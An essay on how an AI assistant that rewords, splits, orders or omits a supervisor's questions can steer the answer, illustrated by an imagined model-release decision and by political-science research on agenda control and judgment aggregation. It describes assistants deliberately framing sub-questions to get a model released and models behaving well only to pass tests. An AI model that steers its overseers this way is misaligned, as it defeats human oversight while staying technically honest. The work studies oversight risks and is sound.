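# How an AI assistant that restates or splits a question can shape the answer

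## What it means to restate or split an overseer's question

Companies that build AI systems have to judge work that people find harder and harder to judge, and several proposed methods give the human supervisor an AI assistant. The assistant may answer the supervisor's question as asked, put it into other words, or split it into smaller questions and combine the replies into an answer. Political scientists have studied how the person who picks the questions for a vote in a committee or parliament can sometimes change the decision without lying or changing anyone's mind. It is not obvious how much of this power an AI assistant has over the supervisor.

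Suppose a company has finished training a model. The *overseer*, meaning the person (or the weaker AI model) who must judge a question with an assistant's help, asks: "Is this model safe to release?" The assistant has the test reports. It comes back with "Did it pass the agreed tests?" and splits that into three sub-questions:

1. Did the model score below the danger thresholds on the capability tests?
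2. Has the company fixed every way around the safeguards that its testers found?
3. Did the model follow its instructions in the trial runs?

The overseer checks the reports, answers yes to all three and signs the release. Suppose also that all three answers are correct.

The case is imaginary, but it uses ordinary parts of AI safety testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, describes capability tests with thresholds and "red teams" who try to break a model's safeguards.

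### Four choices

Any new wording of the overseer's question is a *restatement*, whether or not it keeps the meaning. The assistant's restatement changes the meaning, because a model can pass every agreed test and still be dangerous. The tests may have missed something, or the model may have behaved well in order to pass. Shah and colleagues take the second risk seriously enough to want tools that look inside a model and check for it, which they did not yet have in 2025. Smaller changes of wording can matter too. When there is little evidence either way, an overseer could honestly answer no to both "Do we know that it is safe?" and "Do we know of a reason to hold it back?", even though the first answer supports holding the model back and the second supports releasing it.

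*Decomposition* means replacing one question with several sub-questions and combining their answers into an answer to the first. A question can usually be split in more than one way. The assistant could have asked separately about misuse by outsiders and about the model acting against its developer's intent, which is how Shah and colleagues divide the risks they care most about. Or it could have asked which argument for safety the company relies on, such as that the model could not do severe harm even if it tried, or that someone would notice and stop it. Each split sends the overseer to different evidence. A decomposition also needs a rule for combining the answers, and nobody stated the one used here, which is that three yeses make a yes. That rule hides how doubt about each answer adds to doubt about the whole. An overseer who is 90 percent sure of each answer, with independent doubts,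 should be only about 73 percent sure that all three are right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

The order of the items may affect how the overseer reads them, even though the overseer answers all of them in this case. It would matter more if the overseer ran short of time after the first item. If the capability scores come first, the overseer learns that the model cannot do much harm, and the item about safeguards may then seem routine. An overseer who reads about the safeguards first would already know about the successful break-ins when reading the same scores. The assistant has to choose some order, and whether that choice affects real readers in this way is an empirical question.

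The assistant's omissions are harder to notice, because the overseer has nothing in front of them to object to. None of the sub-questions covered whether the model would behave the same way if it could not tell a test from real use. The yes-or-no question about passing the tests also left out the option of releasing the model to a small group of vetted users, a measure that Shah and colleagues list for models with dangerous capabilities. *Setting the Agenda*, a book about party power in the US Congress, similarly argues that even a majority party that could not change the result of any single vote might greatly affect the overall outcome by keeping some issues from coming to a vote.

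All four choices can go wrong without any ill intent. Suppose the assistant took its wording from the last release file, split the question by the headings of the test reports, put the parts in the order of the reports, and left out whatever had no report. An assistant trying to get the model released might have produced the same three questions, and the overseer could not tell from the questions which kind of assistant had written them.

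Some evidence suggests that slanted selection arises without anyone designing it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision, found that an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A separate group used a chatbot prompted to flatter more. By the same mechanism, an overseer who already leans towards release might get questions that lean that way. But the slant did not push participants further in the direction they started from. People who had leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, so the slant in the material is not enough to predict its effect on a decision.

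An assistant could also deliberately restate or split a question to shape the answer, and a rule of honesty would not prevent this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an honest AI debater may still be free to choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

### Agenda control and what it is not

In political science, an *agenda* is the set of questions or options put to those who decide, together with their grouping and order. In everyday use, the word can also mean a hidden aim, as it does when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions "avoiding steering users with an agenda". An assistant with no aims of its own still sets an agenda in the political science sense as soon as it gives the overseer a list of questions.

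In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016), the economist Franz Dietrich defines an agenda as the set of propositions on which a group forms yes-or-no judgments, each paired with its negation. Its *scope* is everything that a consistent and complete set of answers would settle, including propositions nobody asked about. If a group judges whether it is sunny and whether it is warm, it also settles whether it is both sunny and warm. Two agendas are *equivalent* if they have the same scope. For example, asking about sun and warmth separately settles the same things as asking about each of the four combinations of the two. Dietrich regards equivalent agendas as essentially one decision problem under different framings.

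The assistant's list in the release case fails this test. Three yeses establish that the model passed the agreed tests, but they show that it is safe only if the overseer also accepts that a model which passes these tests is safe. The decision depends on that further claim, and nobody asked the overseer about it. A restatement can therefore either replace the question with one that settles something else, as here, or present the same question in an equivalent form that still draws a different answer.

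*Agenda control* is the power to affect a decision by choosing the agenda, without changing anyone's beliefs or preferences. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), a study that grew out of a flying club's vote on its aircraft fleet, concluded that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. The study could not determine how wide that range was. The definition of agenda control does not depend on motive. In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair may sincerely believe that inflation is coming or may just want higher interest rates. The analysis leaves the motive open because the chair has the same opportunity either way.

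An assistant can restate or split a question without meaning to mislead anyone, which is the main difference from lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending the other to believe it true. Questions are not statements, so under this definition rewording, splitting or ordering them cannot be lying, and neither can leaving something out. *Paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, is closer. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. An assistant would be paltering too if it knew of an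 untested danger but answered "Is it safe?" with "It passed all the agreed tests", hoping the overseer would take that as a yes. Some philosophers define lying more broadly, so that it includes withholding information in order to deceive. But paltering and these broader kinds of lying still require an intent to mislead, which the assistant that merely followed the paperwork did not have.

Developers have begun to write rules that cover more than lying. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. The scoring guide in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own choices, deducts four points if an assistant steers an important decision with biased framing or leading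 statements, and eight if it makes the decision outright or pushes hard for one choice. These rules cover much of what an assistant could do to an overseer on purpose, but they fit accidents less well, because Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs and an assistant can choose sub-questions badly without trying to mislead anyone.

Agenda control also differs from persuasion about the facts, because it can work without changing the overseer's beliefs. If the assistant had shown the overseer a new test result, and the overseer had come to think the model was safer, that would have been legitimate persuasion. With agenda control, the overseer may have doubts about the model, keep those doubts, and sign anyway because none of the three questions addressed them. In the 1980s the political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by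 arranging the choice, to distinguish it from rhetoric, which tries to change what people want.

Changing the result is easier to distinguish from changing opinions with a committee than with a single overseer. Committee members can keep all their opinions while a different set of votes produces a different result. With one person, the questions may also change what that person thinks. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*, a shift in judgment caused by describing the same matter in another way. A restatement can change both the result and the person's opinion at once, and it may be hard to tell from outside which happened.

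Overseers should want honest clarification, even though it also changes the question, because words like "safe" are vague. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, an early statement of how the company wanted its models to behave, listed asking clarifying questions when necessary among the defaults. Clarification differs from silent substitution because the overseer chooses which question gets answered. The assistant could have written that the reports could show only whether the model passed its tests, and asked whether that was what the overseer wanted to know. The overseer would then have seen the proposed substitution, and the original question would have stayed open until they replied. The assistant would still have had some influence, since a clarifying question that offers two readings of "safe" steers the overseer toward those two.

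### Why an overseer would want such an assistant

Nobody would take these risks if the overseer could judge the model's work directly. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods by which a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites definitions that show the term's emphasis shifting from making effective use of scarce human attention (2016) to supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills (2022). Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, so they plan to use AI systems in the supervision itself. Their approach systematically reduces any question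 that is too hard to supervise to questions they hypothesize people can supervise. They also concede that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and a choice of questions could exploit that bias. This is still mostly a plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

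One family of proposals relies on decomposition, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. *Iterated amplification*, the best-known version, combines answers to easier sub-questions into answers to hard questions, then trains an AI on the combined answers. *AGISF Week 4*, an outline from a 2023 course on AI safety in Paris, explains the amplifying step with a question in theoretical physics that a layperson could not answer in 15 minutes. That person gets 100 helpers with 15 minutes each, and every helper gets 100 helpers of their own. The ten thousand people at the bottom each work on a question that someone above them wrote, and the hope is that they can contribute without knowing the big picture. But most of them could not tell if a question higher up was a poor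 substitute for the original.

*Debate* relies on an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The release case has no opponent, so it is closer to what *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can only question it. A rival assistant might well have said that passing the tests is not the same as being safe. In the basic form of debate, though, both systems are given the question and compete over the answer. If someone has already replaced "Is it safe?" with "Did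 it pass?", the better debater will be the one that is right about the tests.

People who think about AI oversight can draw different lessons from this. One is that whoever sets the questions largely sets the conclusion. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) quotes a similar line, that defining the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power. Another lesson is that decomposition and debate themselves keep this power in check, because small questions are easier to verify and an opponent can attack a misleading one. A third is that no question has a neutral form, so the aim must be to hold whoever chose the questions accountable for the choice.

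## The view that whoever sets the agenda sets the outcome

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that defining the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power. He reasoned that people disagree about far more things than they can fight over at once, and that each dispute divides the public along a different line. Whoever chooses the dispute therefore also determines who is on each side. For example, a group that would win an argument about taxes may be in the minority when the argument is about religion.

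In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that researchers who measured power by who won contested decisions were missing the issues that never come to a decision. They imagined a professor who is angry about a long-standing university policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but then says nothing. The minutes show no dispute or vote, although the people who benefit from the policy may have won something.

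Silence is hard to build a theory on, though, because it has many causes. The professor may have been afraid, found no support, or had second thoughts. Later researchers mostly studied cases where the options and everyone's preferences are known, so they could work out what outcome a different agenda would have produced.

### Heresthetic in the Roman Senate

In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), William Riker collected historical cases of heresthetic. Some of the politicians in these cases control the agenda, and some raise a new side of an issue to divide a united opposition. Others vote strategically, which means voting against the option they prefer at one stage because they expect a better final result.

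One case, which Riker took from a letter by Pliny the Younger, has an agenda setter and a strategic voter. The consul Afranius Dexter died in AD 105, and nobody could establish whether he had killed himself or his servants had killed him, perhaps on his own orders. The Senate had to decide what to do with his freedmen (former slaves). Pliny's group wanted to acquit them, a second group wanted to banish them to an island, and a third wanted to execute them. Pliny's group was the largest, but the other two together outnumbered it.

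The senators who wanted death and those who wanted banishment were sitting together, as one party against acquittal. If the Senate had counted them that way, acquittal would have lost, and a second vote would presumably have settled on banishment, which Pliny's group preferred to death. Pliny insisted that the Senate count the three groups separately, arguing that people who wanted such different things were not on the same side. He got his way. If everyone had then stuck to their first choice, the freedmen would have gone free. But the leader of the group that wanted death saw that acquittal was about to win, so he dropped his proposal and backed banishment. His followers went with him, and banishment won.

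Nobody in this story changed his mind about what the freedmen deserved, yet the method of counting could have decided whether they were exiled or freed. Pliny failed only because one opponent worked out in time how the vote would go.

### Choosing the order of votes

Suppose three members of a company's board must choose between releasing a model fully, releasing it only to vetted users, and holding it back. They rank the options like this:

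- Member 1: full release, limited release, hold
- Member 2: limited release, hold, full release
- Member 3: hold, full release, limited release

(Member 3 thinks that a limited release brings most of the risk and little of the benefit.) Members 1 and 3 prefer a full release to a limited one. Members 1 and 2 prefer a limited release to holding back. Members 2 and 3 prefer holding back to a full release. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle, which political scientists call a majority cycle. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on the order:

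| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or limited | Full | Full or hold | Hold |
| Limited or hold | Limited | Limited or full | Full |
| Hold or full | Hold | Hold or limited | Limited |

The option that comes in last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can have any of the three.

The Marquis de Condorcet noticed such cycles in the eighteenth century. For a long time they looked like a curiosity, as Palfrey (2005) recounts in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, a memoir of the political scientist who showed otherwise. McKelvey's theorem of 1976 has these conditions:

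- The options are all the points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whatever lies nearer to it.
- The group decides by majority, with each new proposal going up against the winner of the last vote.
- No point is unbeaten. For every point in the space, there is another that a majority prefers.

Under these conditions, a chain of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. The last condition almost always holds. With three voters, it fails only when their ideal points lie on one straight line. A setter who knows everyone's ideal point, and faces voters who always vote for the nearer option, can use such a chain to bring the group to any outcome. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result well beyond preferences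 based on distance.

A small example shows how the chain works. Member 1's ideal is (0, 0), member 2's is (4, 0) and member 3's is (0, 4). The starting policy is (1, 1), which is fairly central. Negative numbers mean less than member 1 wants. The table gives the distance between each member's ideal and the policy, so lower is better.

| Policy | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
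| Start: (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 2 and 3 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | 1 and 2 |
| (−2.8, −2.8) | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 1 and 3 |
| (6.7, 6.7) | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 2 and 3 |

Each proposal is nearly the mirror image of the previous policy across the line joining two members' ideal policies. Those two members gain very slightly and vote yes, while the third may lose a great deal. After four honest majority votes, the group has a policy that all three members like much less than the one they started with. McKelvey's proof used a similar construction, and Palfrey describes the proof as containing a recipe for a clever agenda setter.

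### Making a single offer

When the options lie along one line, such as the size of a budget, and each voter likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal, there are no cycles, and the median voter's ideal beats every other option. Even then, the setter keeps power if no one else can make proposals, as Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their setter is something like a school superintendent who wants the largest budget the voters will accept. The voters can only accept or reject the offer, and if they reject it, they get a fallback set by law.

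Suppose the median voter wants to spend 10, the fallback is 4, and all voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. The median voter is then indifferent between 4 and 16, because each is 6 away from 10. Everyone who wants to spend more than 10 prefers 16 to 4. So any proposal between 4 and 16 passes, and the setter proposes 16, or slightly less to be safe.

In general, the most the setter can get is 20 minus the fallback, so a fallback of 8 allows only 12 and a fallback of 0 allows 20. If the fallback is already 10 or more, no increase will pass. The setter therefore does better when the fallback is worse for voters. Romer and Rosenthal reached the surprising conclusion that most voters may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them, because this raises the fallback and weakens the threat. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district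 needed voters' approval only for spending above a legal limit. That limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so it varied widely for reasons unrelated to current needs.

The voting model simplifies by assuming that everyone votes, that the setter knows what they all want, and that there is only one vote. But the setter's power comes from the lack of competing proposals, not from these assumptions. If any voter could propose 10, 10 would win. The overseer who had to choose between releasing the AI model and holding it back, with no mention of a limited release, was in much the same position as these voters.

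### Grouping the options

A setter can also decide which options the group votes on together. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, in "Agenda Influence and Its Implications" (1977), explained this with a club that has to plan a banquet. Here is a version with five members, who must choose French or Mexican food and formal or casual dress:

| Members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
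| Two | French, formal | Mexican, casual | French, casual | Mexican, formal |
| Two | Mexican, casual | French, casual | Mexican, formal | French, formal |
| One | French, casual | Mexican, casual | French, formal | Mexican, formal |

Suppose the club votes on food first, and everyone votes for the food in their favourite banquet. French wins by three to two. The club then votes on dress. The two members who favour casual Mexican side with the fifth member, and casual wins by three to two, so the club will have a casual French dinner.

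If the group settles the dress first, casual wins by three to two, and then Mexican beats French by four to one. Both agendas contain the same two questions and allow the same four answers. A casual Mexican dinner would beat every other option in a straight vote, but it loses if the food comes first, even though four of the five members prefer it to the dinner they then get.

Levine and Plott had tried something similar on real people. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, their companion paper, earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the planes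 and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

Levine and Plott's agenda took the members through five questions about the fleet, one after another, and the members never voted on complete fleets side by side. The club ended up with the sort of fleet that Levine and Plott had been aiming for, even though, going by the members' preferences, a different fleet would have beaten every other in a pairwise vote.

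This story comes from one meeting of one club, and no second club with the same members voted on a different agenda. The two people who reported it had also wanted the result. So they ran a laboratory test in which they set the preferences themselves, using 21 payoff schedules that fixed how much money participants would earn from each of five options. They tried four agendas. To predict the winner, they had to make an assumption about how people choose between groups of options. Some might vote for the group that contains their favourite, some against the group that contains their worst option, and some for the group that looks best on average.

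Three of the four agendas gave the predicted result. The fourth did not, because of a straw vote. A straw vote is non-binding, but it shows people how much support each option has, and the predictions assumed that people knew little beyond their own payoffs. Participants who see that their favourite cannot win have a reason to stop voting for the group that contains it and look for an acceptable option that can win.

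### When voters look ahead

The results on order and grouping assume that voters treat each vote as if it were the last, but the three board members may look ahead. In the first order in the table, member 1 can see that a full release would win the first vote and then lose to holding back, which is member 1's last choice. A limited release would beat holding back, so member 1 votes for a limited release in the first round, and it wins both votes.

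The same reasoning leads the group to the casual Mexican dinner. The two members who want a formal French dinner can see that voting for French food will get them a casual French one, which they like less than a casual Mexican one, so they vote for Mexican. Whenever one option would beat every other head to head, voters who all look ahead correctly will choose it under any sequence of two-way votes.

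The chair can still get any of the three results when the board looks ahead, but each one now requires a different order than before. A limited release now wins in the first order, holding back wins in the second, and a full release wins in the third.

Whether foresight protects voters depends on what political scientists call covering. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, trace how this idea came to limit McKelvey's picture. Nicholas Miller had suggested in 1980 that strategic voters would limit the setter's power. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that if the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the setter cannot reach any option that the starting point covers. The options that nothing covers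 make up the *uncovered set*. All three options in the board's cycle belong to this set, which is why the chair keeps so much power. In the four-vote chain, every member prefers (1, 1) to (6.7, 6.7), so whatever beats (1, 1) must also beat (6.7, 6.7), and voters with foresight would never end up at (6.7, 6.7).

Feld and colleagues also found limits that do not depend on foresight. To build the chain, the setter had to know all three members' ideals exactly, and member 1 had to support the third proposal because it was at a distance of 3.96 instead of 4.03. A voter who ignored such small gains would have broken the chain. The proposals also jump from one side of the space to the other. Feld and colleagues showed that the closer a committee comes to having an unbeaten point, the longer and more elaborate a chain must be to lead away from the centre. And under normal British and American parliamentary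 procedure, the existing policy enters the last vote. In the example, (6.7, 6.7) would then face (1, 1) and lose by three to nothing. Under that rule, the setter can do no better than pick a favourite among the policies that beat the existing one and offer it alone, as in Romer and Rosenthal.

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* found that agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows. Earlier research on strategic voting had considered only agendas in which each new proposal is put to a vote against the previous winner, but Congress and other bodies often use other kinds.

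A stronger reply came from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to fix the agenda in advance, whereas many real chairs can wait for the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues use an example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter prefers them in that order, and the existing policy is *z*, the setter's least favourite. There are three voters:

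- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

All three prefer *z* to *w*. With a fixed agenda and voters who look ahead, the best the setter can get is *x*. If the setter can instead choose each proposal as the meeting goes on, with three rounds of voting, they propose in each round the policy they like best among those a majority prefers to the current one. The setter therefore proposes *y* first, then *x*, then *w*.

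Perfect foresight does not help the voters. If they reject *y* in the first round, the setter will use the remaining two rounds to move from *z* to *y* and then to *x*. If they accept *y*, the setter will use those rounds to move to *x* and then to *w*. The first vote is therefore a choice between *x* and *w*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*. The same comparison decides the second vote. The group ends up with *w*, although every voter would rather have kept *z*.

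Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a setter of this kind always gets their favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. In the standard model, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions but typically fails with one or two. A setter with a simple issue can therefore gain by bundling it with others, including ones already settled. The result also requires a deadline, because the setter loses much of this power if the group can keep reopening the question forever.

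An AI assistant can easily write each sub-question after seeing the answer to the last one. If results about committees carry over to a single overseer at all, an assistant that does this has the more powerful kind of control, and a fixed release date would give it the deadline. An assistant that must hand over its whole list of sub-questions at the start is closer to the setter in Shepsle and Weingast's theorem.

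### How real committees respond

The theorems describe voters who either never look ahead or do so perfectly. People in experiments behave in other ways, some of which help the setter. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) describes an experiment in which 225 participants, most of them students, voted in committees of three on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the other two. Selfish members would vote down every proposal, so the order would not matter.

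The members traded votes, supporting other people's proposals in the hope of getting support for their own, even though they could not talk to each other or make binding deals. This favoured proposals that came up early. When a chair set the order and everyone could see the votes, members voted for a proposal that lost them points 75 percent of the time if it came first, 51 percent if it came second and 28 percent if it came third. A similar pattern appeared when a computer set the order at random, so the chairs did not create the advantage, but they learned to use it. They put their own proposal first in 61 percent of rounds, and did so more often as the experiment went on.

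Members could punish chairs for putting their own proposals first, and some did. When votes were secret, members whose own proposal came last supported the opening proposal only 19 percent of the time if it belonged to the chair, compared with 48 percent if it belonged to someone else. When votes were open, the figures were 60 and 76 percent. With open votes, however, members whose proposal came second were more likely to support the opening proposal if it belonged to the chair. Overall, the punishment was too weak to stop chairs from putting their own proposals first. Fischbacher and Schudy found that a chair could profit from controlling the order even in a situation where, on the usual assumptions about selfish voters, that control is worthless.

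Forty years after the flying club, Plott returned to agenda control with an experiment on grouping. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, gave groups of ten people fifteen options, one of which would have beaten every other in a vote of the whole group. The experimenters tried to get other options chosen. They divided both the people and the options between two subcommittees. Each subcommittee picked one of its options by majority vote, then all ten voted between the two winners. By choosing who sat on each subcommittee, the experimenters could ensure that their target won in one and that the other picked an option that would lose to it in the final vote.

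The target won in 27 of 30 trials, while picking options at random would have produced it about twice. There was very little strategic voting, as 94.5 percent of the votes on motions went to the option the voter really preferred. But participants were poorly equipped to vote strategically, because they could not talk and did not know one another's preferences. The experimenters knew those preferences because they had set them. Plott and Merlob warn would-be manipulators that their control may fail if members of different subcommittees coordinate.

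In other sessions the experimenters tried a more visible kind of power. They gave each subcommittee a chairman, and no proposal could go to a vote without the chairman's support. The experimenters got their target in only 10 of these 30 trials, and 15 percent of the participants said afterwards that the process was fair. In the sessions without a chairman, where the experimenters had nearly always got what they wanted, 55 percent said the process was fair, and 80 percent said the results accurately reflected people's preferences.

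## How splitting a question into parts can reverse the answer

Groups vote on what is true as well as on what to do, and in both cases the person who chooses the questions can change the result. In Dietrich's central bank example, the chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of the three members think they won't. So the chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others: whether GDP will grow, and whether prices will rise if it does.

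| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will GDP grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does growth imply inflation? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each member's answers are consistent. Member 2 accepts the link between growth and inflation but expects no growth, and member 3 expects growth but rejects the link. A majority says yes to each of the new questions, and those two answers together imply that prices will rise, so the board has committed itself to a conclusion that most of its members reject. Members 1 and 3 form the majority on growth, and members 1 and 2 form the majority on the link, but only member 1 believes both.

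### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the same pattern in courts in the 1980s. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) retells it with three judges. The plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge thinks there was a contract but no breach. The second thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant would have broken it if there had been one. The third thinks there was a contract and a breach. Two judges therefore accept that there was a contract and two accept that there was a breach, but two would rule for the defendant. Kornhauser later named this the *doctrinal paradox*.

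If the court follows the *premise-based procedure*, it votes on each premise separately and derives the verdict from the results, so the plaintiff wins. If it follows the *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes directly on the verdict, and the plaintiff loses. When the conclusion requires every premise to be true, splitting the question can change a no to a yes but not the reverse, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts each premise. Suppose every member of a release board thinks an AI model is dangerous, but each fears a different danger. The board would refuse to release the model if it voted on overall safety, but would clear it if it voted on each danger separately.

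The judges all accept the legal rule that connects the premises to the verdict, whereas the bank's board had to vote on the connection itself. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) recount that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit changed the court case in the same way, by adding the legal doctrine to the issues the judges vote on. An AI assistant may split a question without an agreed rule for combining the answers or a vote on one, as in the release case, where nobody stated the rule.

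### Equivalent questions with different answers

The bank's two agendas are not equivalent, meaning they differ in scope. The original question always settles whether prices will rise, but the new pair does so only if the board expects growth, because prices might still rise for some other reason without it. This example therefore leaves open whether a split that settles exactly the same propositions could also reverse the answer.

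The court case shows that it can. Suppose the judges still vote on whether there was a contract, but instead of voting on whether there was a breach, they vote on whether "there was a contract" and "there was a breach" are either both true or both false. Anyone who answers both questions has also said whether there was a breach, so the new pair of questions is equivalent to the original pair.

| | Contract? | Breach? | Both true or both false? |
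|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the court votes on the first two questions, the plaintiff wins. If it votes on the first and third, it finds that there was a contract and that the two statements do not match, so there was no breach and the defendant wins. The judges hold the same opinions in both cases and decide each question by majority. The third question is odd, but it is logically just as good as the second.

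### Why changing the voting rule does not help

Perhaps majority voting is at fault. Dietrich asked which rules for combining judgments would protect a group against its agenda setter, and focused on two requirements.

The first is *independence*, which requires the group's answer to a question to depend only on the members' answers to that question. Without it, a setter could reverse the answer to one question by adding or removing other questions.

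The second is *implicit consensus preservation*. Anything that follows from every member's answers must also follow from the group's answers, even if nobody asked about it. Dietrich shows that this means the group's full set of answers must always match that of at least one member, though not necessarily the same member each time. Each member's answers imply that at least one member's full set is correct, so the group's answers must imply it too.

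Majority voting satisfies independence but can violate the second requirement. Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, give an example with three experts and three propositions, which fits the release case:

| | Low capability scores? | Safeguards fixed? | Follows instructions? | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
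| Expert 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three experts believe that something is wrong with the model, yet the majority answers to the first three questions say that nothing is.

Dietrich proved that, for almost all agendas, only dictatorial rules satisfy both requirements. A rule is dictatorial if the group always adopts one particular member's answers. The theorem applies to groups of at least three members. It assumes that the rule works for every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments and always produces consistent and complete group judgments.

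The proof idea is easiest to follow with three logically unconnected questions. Suppose only some members are on the winning side of the first question, and the second question divides them so that only one subgroup has won both times. On the third question, let that subgroup give one answer and everyone else the other. If the subgroup loses, no member has won all three questions, so the group's answers match no member's. The second requirement forbids this, so the subgroup must win, however small it is. By independence, it would also have won if the first two votes had gone differently. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller subgroups eventually leaves one member who can outvote all the others on some question. That member must also win every other question, because otherwise there would again be a case where nobody had won all three.

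The first kind of exception is an agenda with at most two questions. In a group of three, any two majorities share a member, so at least one member holds both majority answers. The second is a *nested* agenda, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1 percent, at most 2 percent, or at most 3 percent. Each member's answers switch from no to yes at some point, and majority voting gives the answers of the member whose switching point is in the middle.

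The chair's two-question agenda at the bank falls under the first exception, but it still worked because the chair could choose between agendas, and the exception concerns only what happens within one. Dietrich also considers a setter who could have chosen a longer agenda that includes the short one. If the group wants to rule out reversals of its stated answers, and of anything all its members accept, a dictatorship on the longer agenda also applies to the shorter one. If it wants to rule out reversals of everything its answers imply, the rule for any agenda with more than one question must be dictatorial or give the same answers whatever the members think.

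### What a group can still do

The theorem shows that a setter will sometimes be able to manipulate the group, but not that anyone will do so. The chair at the bank could succeed only by knowing how the members would vote. For many combinations of opinions, every reasonable agenda leads to the same answer. Dietrich assumes that members' judgments do not depend on which questions they are asked. If their judgments do depend on the questions, as psychological research on wording might suggest, the setter has other ways to manipulate the group that the theorem does not cover.

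The second requirement is also very demanding. If every member ranks the same candidate second, the group must too, although many standard voting rules could put that candidate first. A group that drops this requirement has better options, such as accepting a proposition only when every member does. Splitting a question would then never produce a yes that some member rejects, as long as all members accept the link between the premises and the conclusion. The court would rule against the plaintiff under either procedure. But one mistaken member can block a correct yes. The wording also matters more, because a board that needs unanimity to call a model safe will often hold it back, while one that needs unanimity to call it dangerous will often release it.

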